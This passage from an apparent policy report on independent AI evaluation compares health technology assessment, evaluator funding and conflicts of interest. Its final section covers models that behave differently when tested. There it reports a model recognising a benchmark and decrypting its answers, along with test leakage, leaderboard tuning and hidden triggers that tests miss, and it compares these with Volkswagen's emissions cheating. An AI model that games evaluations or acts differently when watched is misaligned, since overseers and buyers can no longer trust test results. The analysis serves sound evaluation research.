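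An evaluator that is independent of one interested party may still depend on another. A laboratory funded by ten insurers, for example, doesn't depend on vendors but does depend on payers. In NICE's case, the payer and the government are nearly the same, because the Department of Health and Social Care funds both NICE and the NHS. The department wants to limit drug spending but also to keep drug companies investing in Britain. These aims put opposing pressures on NICE, which may protect its independence as long as neither dominates.

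The 40 councils in the hypothetical housing assistant example would also have mixed motives. A council leader who had publicly called the assistant a triumph would have as much reason as the vendor to dislike a bad report.

### How NICE divides the work

NICE guards against vendor influence mainly by having an outside group, usually academic, analyse the evidence and a separate committee judge it. The vendor can comment but does not choose the group or the committee.

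In technology appraisals, a company can also appeal. It has to show that NICE acted unfairly, went beyond its powers or reached a conclusion that was unreasonable on the evidence. If the appeal panel agrees, it sends the guidance back to the committee. The panel doesn't write its own guidance, so it can't approve the drug itself.

### Vendors' fees

Vendors pay for part of NICE's work. In the year to March 2026, NICE spent about £90 million. The health department's grant covered 70 per cent of that, and fees for appraising medicines covered £13.8 million, or about 15 per cent. NICE's *Costs* gives the standard fee for a single appraisal as £186,100, or £46,525 for a small company.

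NICE's terms leave a company very little to negotiate. According to NICE's *Charging procedure*, regulations oblige NICE to recover its costs from the company that expects to market the product. NICE normally wants the whole fee before the appraisal starts and can pause the work if the money doesn't arrive. There is no contract, and any conditions a company attaches to a purchase order have no effect. The fee is the same whether the committee recommends the drug or rejects it.

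The government introduced the fees after a 2018 consultation, when it wanted NICE to rely less on public money. Pink Sheet's *As Appraisal Fees Loom, NICE Says No To Industry Calls For Reform* reports that drug companies wanted to discuss changes to the appraisal process in return, and that NICE ruled out any negotiation.

Companies can still decline to take part. Of the 98 medicine evaluations that NICE counted in 2025 to 2026, 66 ended in a recommendation and seven in a rejection. NICE terminated the other 25 because the company sent no evidence or sent evidence that didn't meet NICE's specifications. NICE says it recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, but that figure appears to leave out the terminated evaluations. The share is about two-thirds when they are included.

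NICE also earned £4.4 million from commercial work, mainly NICE Advice, a service that companies pay to help them plan their evidence. The advice doesn't bind the committees, but an organisation that advises a company on its evidence and later judges that evidence has a reason to find its own advice sound.

Fees on this scale suit drugs better than software. The housing assistant earns its vendor £800,000 a year from the 40 councils, and NICE's standard fee would take 23 per cent of that. The small-company fee would take only 6 per cent, but it would cover less than a tenth of the £600,000 shared evaluation. The councils, taxpayers or the large developer whose model the assistant uses would have to pay most of the cost.

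### Ministers and the threshold

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced a rise in NICE's thresholds for medicines, as part of a trade agreement with the United States. Eight days later, ministers began consulting on giving themselves the power to set the thresholds.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the 203 responses. Seventy-six per cent opposed letting NICE skip consultation when it changes its methods on a minister's orders, and political interference was the most common worry. Businesses were much keener, and 89 per cent of those that replied wanted the power to give such orders to cover all NICE guidance on health spending. Ministers took the power but limited it to technology appraisals and the equivalent programme for very rare diseases. They can't use it to change NICE's other methods or to decide on a particular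 drug.

The case for the change is that somebody has to choose how much a tax-funded health service will pay for better health, and voters can remove ministers. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, accepted this in the announcement by NICE (2025), saying, "It is right that government decides on the level of health spend." *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, also argues that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, including economic growth. Ministers made the change openly, for every medicine at once. A council could likewise decide to tolerate two wrong letters in every hundred without telling its evaluator how many to find.

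The case against is that the threshold is partly a matter of fact, because it is meant to represent the health other patients lose. Bangor University (2026) cites research from the University of York suggesting that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment. Those figures imply that the NHS can gain a QALY through treatment for about £14,600. If so, a new medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes about two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. The government raised the threshold as part of a trade deal that drug companies also wanted, not because that estimate had changed.

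People disagree about how much the wider deal will harm patients. European Medical Journal's *UK-US trade deal could divert £45bn from NHS services* reports an estimate of up to 229,000 preventable deaths in England by 2036 if the NHS gets no extra money. A critique, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the estimate counts no health benefit from the medicines the NHS would buy. NICE expects the higher threshold to add only three to five recommendations a year. Marshall (2026) reports in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* that the drug industry's trade body is more enthusiastic.

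Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, argue that ministers acted unlawfully and in June 2026 asked the courts for permission to challenge the new power. NICE's leaders can still disagree with ministers in public. By February, its new chief executive, Jonathan Benger, had told the *Financial Times* that further increases would bring diminishing returns.

The committees still judge each drug for themselves, so NICE has kept its independence where vendors would most like to influence it. But it has lost control of the standard, which ministers can now change again after further lobbying. For AI, a government could reasonably set the pass mark if the evaluator published its measurements separately. Readers could then see whether a product had improved or the government had lowered the mark.

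### The growth goals

The Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals*, published in July 2026, sets out five goals that the government agreed with NICE. NICE is to finish 60 per cent of new medicine appraisals within 240 working days, up from 40 per cent, and to cut the wait between a medicine's approval by the MHRA and NICE's guidance by at least three months. By March 2027 it should publish guidance on four AI technologies that the health secretary has referred to it. It is also to help reduce barriers to British companies selling abroad.

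None of the goals requires NICE to recommend products more often. NICE could meet them by rejecting bad products quickly, and faster decisions help patients as well as companies. The department describes the goals as consistent with NICE's independence, and their wording supports that.

The stated purpose of faster appraisals is to encourage companies to launch and invest in Britain, so the vendors' satisfaction becomes a measure of the evaluator's success. An assessor under pressure to finish may accept weaker evidence. Helping British companies sell abroad is also hard to reconcile with judging their products at home.

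The goals exert less pressure than the threshold decision, but their effects would be harder to detect. Outsiders can see a threshold rise from £20,000 to £25,000, but they would not know that a committee had judged a product leniently because the appraisal was running late. An AI evaluator would face more of this pressure because many governments want their departments to adopt AI quickly. Some of its targets should therefore reward caution, such as a target for how often repeating its work confirms its findings.

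### The Peterson Health Technology Institute

The United States has no national body like NICE, so private groups have tried to do parts of its job. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit, began in 2023 with $50 million from the Peterson Center on Healthcare, a philanthropy. It assesses digital health products without taking vendors' money and publishes the results for free.

Its first assessment, in March 2024, covered digital tools for managing type 2 diabetes from eight companies, including Omada, Teladoc and Virta. Most of the tools collect blood sugar readings and coach the user. The institute found that the tools lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more than usual care did. It concluded that most helped too little to justify their price and would raise health spending. Virta's programme, which uses a very low-carbohydrate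 diet, was a possible exception for people who could keep to the diet.

Several vendors objected that the institute had left out relevant studies and lumped different products together. The second objection has some merit, because a class average can hide a good product. But buyers were already paying for these tools, and the companies could have run comparative trials to show how their products differed.

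Philanthropic funding allowed the institute to publish a result that most of the vendors disliked, but gave it no power to demand their data or make insurers act on its findings. The donor's sister foundation campaigns to reduce the US national debt, so the donor isn't neutral on spending. Readers might reasonably check whether the institute gives more weight to costs than to missed benefits. The institute also depends on one donor, who could lose interest.

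### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI, by contrast, included industry from the start. Its members include large hospital groups and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In December 2023, its leaders and two federal health officials published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test health AI on data from many hospitals and share the results, so that small hospitals wouldn't have to do their own testing.

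Critics pointed out that the hospitals most able to run a laboratory, such as the Mayo Clinic and Duke, also develop AI products or work with companies that do, so a start-up might have to send its product to a competitor for testing. Republican members of Congress warned that big companies could use the laboratories to keep smaller ones out. The two officials gave up their non-voting seats on the coalition's board in 2024.

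The coalition drafted rules that would have required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest, but the national network didn't develop as planned. In 2025 the Trump administration's health department made clear that it didn't want the coalition to act as a regulator. By then the coalition was focusing more on guidance for hospitals and a standard label describing how a product was built and tested.

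The critics were right about the conflict of interest, but it is hard to avoid because the organisations with the patient data and skill to test health AI are often the ones that build it. Excluding all of them might have left nobody competent to do the work. It would have been more practical to let them test products but have someone else assign each product to a laboratory.

### Why vendors get lenient evaluators

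Credit ratings show what can happen when the seller chooses the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed.

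Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. They began charging bond issuers instead around 1970, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. A public evaluation of AI has the same problem, because every AI buyer can read it and would prefer that someone else pay for it.

An evaluator paid by the companies whose products it assesses can have a financial incentive to be lenient, even if no one is corrupt. Suppose it has ten clients, each paying £100,000 a year and likely to stay for five years. Failing one client's weak product would lose it that client and £500,000. Passing the product would lose it all ten clients and £5 million, but only if somebody exposed the mistake. The evaluator can therefore expect to lose less money by passing the product whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent.

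The vendor can also shop around for a favourable evaluator. If each of five evaluators independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing the product, a vendor that tries all five and publishes only the best result has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

The example suggests two remedies. If someone other than the vendor assigns the evaluator, the evaluator no longer risks losing its client by failing a weak product. And if someone repeats one evaluation in five, and the repeat catches four out of five wrong passes, the chance of exposure rises to 16 per cent, which makes leniency unprofitable even when vendors choose their evaluators. But this only works if exposure harms the evaluator, and the three big credit rating agencies still dominate their market even though their lenient ratings were exposed.

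An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, tested these remedies together. Economists including Esther Duflo worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, so repeating measurements may work less well for AI. The experiment is still the best evidence that how auditors are appointed and paid affects what they report.

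### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat arrangement for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The process would run like this:

1. A law makes AI companies pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their products need.
2. An oversight body decides which IVOs are competent, and for what kind of work.
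3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified IVOs to bid, each with a written plan for the evaluation.
4. An allocation committee compares the plans on quality first and cost second, and assigns the job. The company can object to an IVO that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but can't choose its own.
5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages, whatever it finds.

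Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting products after a fix. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. Other parts would pay for shared methods, training for new evaluators and public reports. Unlike NICE, IVOs couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a simpler, voluntary version. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them so that none worked too long with one company. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting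 fees. But they want the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, to start the fund, and a company that disliked a report could stop paying.

Compulsory fees would fix that, but the design by Kalkar and colleagues has weak points of its own.

- Pressure would move from the evaluators to the administrator. A handful of very large companies would supply most of the money and would lobby over its budget. American drug companies already pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress renews these every five years after the FDA has negotiated its performance goals with the industry.
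- The administrator would sit under the oversight body, although with its own governance. If a government weakened the oversight body, the administrator would probably suffer too.
- There are few qualified evaluators, and many share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the companies' staff. Random assignment can't produce a sceptic if the pool doesn't contain one.
- Paying for completed stages removes the reward for a favourable result, but it also rewards an evaluator for finishing its plan when it ought to follow up something odd.
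- Nobody knows what the whole system would cost. It needs an oversight body, an administrator, certifiers and an arbitrator, and most of these don't exist yet.

The reserve looks like the most valuable part, and a pooled evaluator could copy it without a new law. If the 40 councils set aside a tenth of their £600,000 shared evaluation budget, a second team could repeat the most important tests, reducing the risk that one mistake would mislead every council.

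### The law so far

American states have begun to pass laws on IVOs, but none has created a fund like this.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed July 2026 | No body named | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
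| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | No, it is a pilot |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Twice-yearly audits of frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year, for very large developers |

California's law restricts its evaluator designation to organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois does require audits, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of the developers. However, it names no body to assign them, so developers will presumably choose and pay their own. Even an auditor that owns no shares in its client could be influenced by wanting next year's contract.

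Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, because a verified company can use its verification to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This also gives companies a reason to prefer a lenient independent verification organization (IVO). The state sets the standards, which should help, but it would be safer if the state also assigned IVOs to companies.

The Illinois law and both federal measures in the table deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Connecticut's pilot is the only one of the five that focuses mainly on deployed AI systems, which is the focus a council buying a housing assistant needs.

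In early December 2026, Congress was still considering the three main proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

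Two developers have already promised a private version of that last idea. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with employee-like access to models before release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build up an evaluation practice.

Unlike a visitor, an evaluator based inside the company can ask engineers about a strange result, see which tests were abandoned, and notice when the company starts to put a launch date ahead of a concern. For a large developer that no single buyer can pressure, embedding an evaluator may be the quickest way to get an outsider close to the evidence.

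Anthropic decides which evaluators get access. Accenture is an awkward choice because it already had a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it stands to gain when customers trust the model. Individual evaluators may still do honest work, but a buyer can't easily tell whether they have.

Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. The companies have a legitimate concern, since an evaluator with an employee's access will see trade secrets and security weaknesses. But a company that reviews a report to remove secrets can also remove criticism. In October, Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues call vague. The phrase doesn't specify who decides how much access is enough.

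A contract could give the evaluator a right to publish after a fixed period, with an outside referee ruling on any passage the company wanted to remove. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, offers a model for protecting embedded evaluators' jobs. Meta pays for the board through a trust, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. Embedded evaluators could also have fixed terms, because someone who works beside the same engineers for years may start to think like them.

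Even a well-protected evaluator at the model's developer wouldn't see the letters that housing officers send, so the councils would still need their own evaluator.

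## General-purpose models without a stated intended use

A NICE committee always knows what a product is for, but an evaluator of a general-purpose model is not told this, even when they can examine the model closely inside the developer's offices. The model can draft a housing letter or explain a rash, and the developer leaves the choice of use to the customer.

### What intended purpose does

The maker of a medical device has to declare what the device is for. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that in Britain this intended purpose comes from the maker's claims on the label, in the instructions for use and in advertising.

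Once an HTA body knows a technology's purpose, it can define the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (PICO). NICE assessed the prostate tools for people with suspected cancer and compared them with a radiologist working without AI. If a company sold the same software for screening healthy men, the comparator might be no scan, and overdiagnosis would be a much bigger concern. NICE wouldn't normally assess that use, because the UK National Screening Committee handles population screening.

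NICE may decline a topic if the intended use is unclear. *Prioritisation board decisions 2025* (2025) records that in November 2025 the board declined tests for the early detection of a liver cancer, partly because it wanted more clarity about their use. Two months later it accepted a topic on surveillance of people at risk of the same cancer. *Prioritisation board decisions 2026* (2026) records that in February the board declined AI-guided ultrasound for blood clots because the tool wasn't accurate enough and had no evidence for its most appropriate use. At the same meeting it accepted AI tools that score sleep studies, which have one clear purpose.

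### One model, three questions

Suppose a hospital buys access to one general-purpose model. Office staff use it to draft emails to suppliers, the personnel department uses it to screen applicants for nursing jobs, and doctors use it to summarise medical notes when patients go home. An assessor would have to ask three questions:

- **Emails.** When office staff check and send the model's drafts, do they spend less time on routine emails than when they write their own, without causing more mistakes or follow-up queries?
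- **Job applicants.** Among people applying for nursing posts, does a shortlist drawn up by the model and reviewed by a recruiter include as many of the suitable applicants, from every group that equality law protects, as a shortlist by two recruiters who read every application?
- **Medical notes.** Among adults leaving hospital after an emergency admission, do summaries drafted by the model and approved by a doctor lead to fewer medication errors and readmissions within 30 days than summaries that doctors write themselves?

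The three questions are about the same model but have almost nothing else in common. The first requires timesheets, the second requires someone to reread rejected applications, and the third requires weeks of patient records.

An overall score can't replace separate results for each use. Suppose model A gets 98 per cent of emails, 70 per cent of shortlisting decisions and 90 per cent of summaries right, while model B gets 86, 85 and 87 per cent. The office should choose A for emails and the personnel department should choose B for shortlisting, but both models average 86 per cent. Real models also have far more than three uses. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues put the number of possible tasks in health alone at hundreds, thousands or more.

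Since the developer hasn't declared a purpose, whoever deploys the model has to specify one. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, takes on the legal duties of a provider, although the EU has moved to postpone those duties.

### Model, product and deployment

Evaluating an AI system may mean evaluating the model, the product or the deployment. The model is what the developer trains and releases. The product is what a software company builds on the model by adding instructions, data sources, checks and a user interface. The deployment is the product as used in one organisation, with its own staff, records and rules about who checks what. Kalkar and colleagues make much the same distinction, and want verification to continue once the system is in use.

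Suppose the hospital's model leaves out an allergy in 1 per cent of its summaries for patients who have one, or 100 in every 10,000. The product compares each draft with the patient's record and corrects 75 of these omissions, leaving 25. Doctors at this hospital read the drafts carefully and correct 20 more, so five remain. At a second hospital using the same model and product, busier doctors correct only five, so 20 remain.

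A test of the model would find 100 omissions and a test of the product would find 25. Both counts would be correct, but a hospital could not learn its own figure from either. Goldsack (2026), in *What we choose to value in the artificial intelligence era of healthcare*, argues more generally that clinical performance often depends as much on implementation as on technical accuracy.

The first hospital could also become like the second. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports a February 2026 discussion among regulators, clinicians and companies, whose views are not MHRA policy. Participants worried that clinicians who find a note-taking tool accurate will stop checking its notes, which would weaken that safeguard as the tool improves.

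### AI note-taking tools

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Many now run on a general-purpose language model. Under MHRA guidance published in July 2026, a tool that only summarises the conversation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. An identical tool is a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and a disclaimer doesn't exempt a tool if its maker makes medical claims elsewhere. A tool that suggests diagnoses is also a device.

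This reversed the NHS's position. NHS England had in effect considered all such tools to be devices, according to the law firm Bristows in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. The Royal College of Physicians would have preferred to keep it that way. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, it argues that a summary involves judgements about what matters, which can influence a diagnosis, and that similar tools may now be treated differently because of their marketing. More of the responsibility for errors will also fall on clinicians and hospitals.

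The college has the better argument about risk, because an allergy missing from a summary does the same harm whatever the maker claimed. The MHRA's rule is easier to apply, since an official can read a claim in minutes but may need months to find out how clinicians use a summary. But the rule lets makers reduce scrutiny by claiming less. Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, so it can only tell the makers of such software what it expects.

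It is unclear whether NICE would fill the gap. In December 2025 its board declined digital support for parents of children with conduct disorder because no regulated product was available. A note-taking tool that needs no approval might be declined for the same reason, or the board might decide that the requirement doesn't apply. The board's published decisions from January to April 2026 don't cover any note-taking tools.

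Other bodies have defined the use themselves and proceeded with evaluation. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) describes the first phase of a publicly funded evaluation in the NHS. Studies consistently found that the tools reduce the time clinicians spend on notes, but rarely tracked how clinicians used the time saved. They also defined "time in notes" differently, and the products and settings vary so much that a finding about one may not apply to another. The next phase will study several NHS sites.

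In the United States, the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) predicts that AI note-taking tools will be among the most rapidly adopted technologies in the history of health care. Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI* reports that the institute, working with eight health systems and ten vendors, found evidence of less burnout but no proven financial return. US law excludes much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a device, and makers of note-taking tools generally rely on this exclusion.

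The EU has no definitive guidance on the matter, though Bristows mentions longstanding rumours that a committee on borderline products is considering a case referred by Norway. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a hospital in Belfast can't rely on the answer the MHRA has given to one in Glasgow. The EU's joint assessments won't help either, because they cover only certain high-risk devices.

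### Chatbots that people ask about symptoms

About a quarter of UK patients use AI and social media for health information, according to Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media*, and 34 per cent of people aged 16 to 25 turn to ChatGPT. The MHRA wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claim for it, but that one a company adapts or promotes for medical purposes probably is.

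In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States. The service draws on health records that users upload, and OpenAI's marketing says it is not for diagnosis. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that such a statement isn't enough to escape FDA regulation. However, Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* explains that general wellness tools fall outside the FDA's definition of a device, and that the agency doesn't intend to enforce its rules on some low-risk tools that fall inside it, such as those for tracking symptoms. Pye (2026) reported that month, in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, that OpenAI was holding the service back from the UK and the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures.

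The delegates at the MHRA's workshop tried to use wording to distinguish medical devices from other software. To them, "You have this disease" sounded like the output of a device, while "You may have this disease" did not. That could work for software with fixed messages, but a chatbot might produce either sentence, depending on how the user asks.

The delegates also considered Numan, a company whose AI health coach counts as a wellness tool. The coach may become a medical device if it begins to explain users' own blood test results, as Numan plans, but anyone can paste the same results into an ordinary chatbot. The delegates feared that strict limits on regulated tools would drive patients to unregulated ones, and they recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That recommendation would be hard to enforce, and some people would lose answers that help them.

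An evaluator can choose a use to test even if the vendor hasn't claimed one. Doctors have long injected the cancer drug Avastin into patients' eyes to treat a common cause of blindness, though its maker never sought approval for that use. Publicly funded trials in the United States and Britain compared it with Lucentis, an approved drug that cost far more, and found similar effects on sight. A public body could likewise test whether adults with a new symptom reach the right level of care more often after consulting a chatbot than after searching the web or ringing the NHS helpline. Researchers who test chatbots from outside still face practical barriers.

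### Three ways to organise the work

Forty hospitals might use the same model for emails, job applicants and medical notes, with a separate product for each use, and the developer might release three versions in a year.

One approach is to assess the most common uses in turn. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues choose what to test by describing "critical user journeys", each with a user, a goal and the steps in between, such as a member of the public checking symptoms or a clinician drafting a discharge summary. They would also test common kinds of misuse. Three uses and three versions of a model would require nine assessments, which is manageable, but this approach ignores differences between hospitals and misses any use that isn't on the list. A list based only on frequency would put emails first and might omit a rare use that could kill someone. A developer that writes its own list could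 also leave out the awkward uses.

Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a stated version, purpose and setting. The record would also name the users, the people the system may affect, the data it draws on, who makes the final decision and what the evaluator left out. Each new version of the model would need a fresh review. This is the most accurate way to describe what an evaluator has found, but assessing every combination separately would require 3 × 3 × 40, or 360, assessments a year.

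They wouldn't require that many. They argue that the same model may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails, and excluding email drafting leaves 240. They also say only that a finding should not transfer "automatically", so a second hospital could reasonably reuse the first hospital's result if it showed that its patients, software and checking arrangements were similar.

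In the third approach, a shared body reports on each version of the model and runs one full study of each use, and each hospital adds a short check of its own.

| Approach | What it covers | What it misses | Work in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common uses in turn | Typical performance in three uses | Other uses, and differences between hospitals | 9 assessments |
| A finding for each version, use and setting | Exactly what the record states | Everything outside the record | 360 assessments, or 240 without emails |
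| Shared report with local add-ons | The model, three uses and each hospital's own practice | Hospitals that skip the check, and faults that fall between two evaluators | 3 model reports, 3 studies and 120 short checks |

The figures in the last row assume that no update makes a study out of date. If a new version did worse at summarising notes, the shared body would have to repeat that study and the hospitals would have to repeat their checks.

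For note-taking tools, the NHS already has much of the local part of evaluation in place. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, says hospital boards should understand what their product can do, review any change in function and monitor the results. Their contracts should let them address problems and audit compliance, including when the vendor updates the AI model. The shared part is less developed, since suppliers certify themselves for the national register and NHS England is still setting up a centre to collect evidence and lessons. Until the centre is running, many hospitals may be answering the same questions separately.

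Splitting the work looks like the best of the three, provided that every finding has the kind of label Kalkar and colleagues propose. Without one, a hospital could easily mistake a good report on the model for a good report on its own discharge summaries. Someone also has to be responsible for faults that appear only when the parts are combined, such as a product that gives the model an outdated allergy list.

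### Hazards that belong to the model

Some people would assess the model first and consider its uses later. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software can do so whether a customer bought it for emails or for medical notes, and criminals won't keep to its intended purpose. The American laws and bills on catastrophic AI risks reflect this view. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to pay more attention to everyday uses, but they too cite recent breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data and outside repositories.

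Testing for misuse, such as whether a model would help someone attack a bank, belongs with a shared evaluator because a hospital couldn't do it. Medicine has a similar division of labour for controlled drugs. Morphine can cause addiction whether a doctor prescribes it for cancer or for a broken leg, and the law restricts the drug itself, separately from decisions about which treatments are worth funding.

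The hazards of a model usually also depend on who can get access to it, what filters the product adds and whether somebody watches for abuse. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over these. The evaluator also needs a comparator, which here is what the same attacker could do with a search engine and the models already available. A model that passes every hazard test may still be bad at a specific task, such as shortlisting nurses. The EU's AI Act covers both the most capable models and high-risk uses.

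### People who are neither users nor patients

HTA usually counts effects on a narrow group of people. NICE considers health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers, along with costs to the NHS and social services. Effects on other patients enter the calculation only through the cost-effectiveness threshold, which works the same way for any product at the same price.

This works fairly well because doctors normally use a health product on the person they are trying to help. In job screening, an employer uses the model on applicants for its own benefit. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a hospital for 20 nursing posts, and the model wrongly rejects 40 of the 200 suitable applicants. The hospital still fills every post from the other 160 and saves its recruiters a week of reading. An assessment of the hospital's costs and the quality of its new nurses would favour the model, although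 40 suitable applicants lost their chance of a job there.

The harm grows if many employers rely on one model. Suppose each of five hospitals wrongly rejects 20 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same suitable person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If all five use the same model and it judges the same application the same way every time, the chance is 20 per cent. An evaluator who studied one hospital at a time would find a 20 per cent error rate in both cases and miss the difference.

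HTA has partial precedents for counting effects on people other than the patient being treated. Assessors count a vaccine's effects on unvaccinated people by modelling how the infection spreads. NICE and NHS England have a separate subscription scheme for new antimicrobials, in which a drug's value includes protecting future patients from resistant infections. In both cases the harm is to health, scientists know roughly how it spreads, and hospitals and laboratories keep records of it.

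An evaluator could create the missing record for rejected applicants by having recruiters review a random sample of the applications the model rejected. The report could then list wrongful rejections beside the hours saved instead of combining the two in one figure. Someone would still have to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, and preferably the employer would not decide alone.

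Victims of a cyberattack are much harder to count. Evaluators can't sample them in advance, because nobody knows how many attackers will use the model or whom they will target, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. The victims may lose money or privacy, which the QALY doesn't measure, and may never learn that an AI model was involved. The record that Kalkar and colleagues propose would at least require the evaluator to name the people a system may affect, but it includes no method for weighing their losses against the buyer's benefits.

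## Models that behave differently when tested

Clinical trials of medical devices assume that a device works the same way whether or not it is being studied. This is true of a pacemaker, so its trial results are also evidence about how it will work in later patients. A general-purpose model, however, may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and a good result may then describe only how it behaves in tests.

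### Blinding and its limits

In a blinded trial, patients don't know whether they got the real product or a dummy, and ideally neither do the staff who treat and assess them. A patient who expects a device to relieve pain may report less of it, and a doctor who believes in the device may judge a borderline recovery generously. Blinding keeps these expectations from favouring one group. But it only hides information from people, so it doesn't protect against a product that can detect when it is being tested.

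A control group keeps the comparison fair when patients take better care of themselves because researchers are watching, since patients in both groups do so. It doesn't help if the product alone performs better under observation, because the researchers will then count the whole difference between the groups as a benefit.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formally states the assumption that a model does no more harm in use than its test results suggest. The assumption can fail when the trigger for bad behaviour is rare in the test (at most a share ε of cases) but common in use. If the evaluator draws n test cases at random, the chance that none contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the invented housing assistant mishandles letters that mention an eviction date, which appears in one in five real letters but only one in 1,000 test letters. A test with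 500 letters has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such letter.

This can happen even if the assistant doesn't recognise the test. If it does recognise tests, real use itself can trigger the fault. In that case ε is close to zero, and adding more test letters of the same kind won't reveal the fault.

### Leaks, tuning and recognition

If test questions and answers get into a model's training data, even by accident, the model can score well from memory. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, leak through academic papers and blog posts, which a model can come across while taking the test. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the test and decrypted the answers.

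The monthly newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports new evidence that leaks are widespread. It also reports that OpenAI no longer considers SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, a reliable measure of the best models, because of flawed questions and probable leaks.

A vendor can also tune its product to a test whose questions it has never seen, if it knows the format. European carmakers did this with fuel tests, for instance by taping over gaps in the bodywork and pumping up the tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official and real fuel use grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in 2015. In AI, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. It came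 second, but the version Meta released was later ranked about 32nd.

Tuning is harmless if the test closely resembles the job, because a vendor that improves the score also improves the product.

The nearest parallel to evaluation awareness is Volkswagen's emissions software. The software detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

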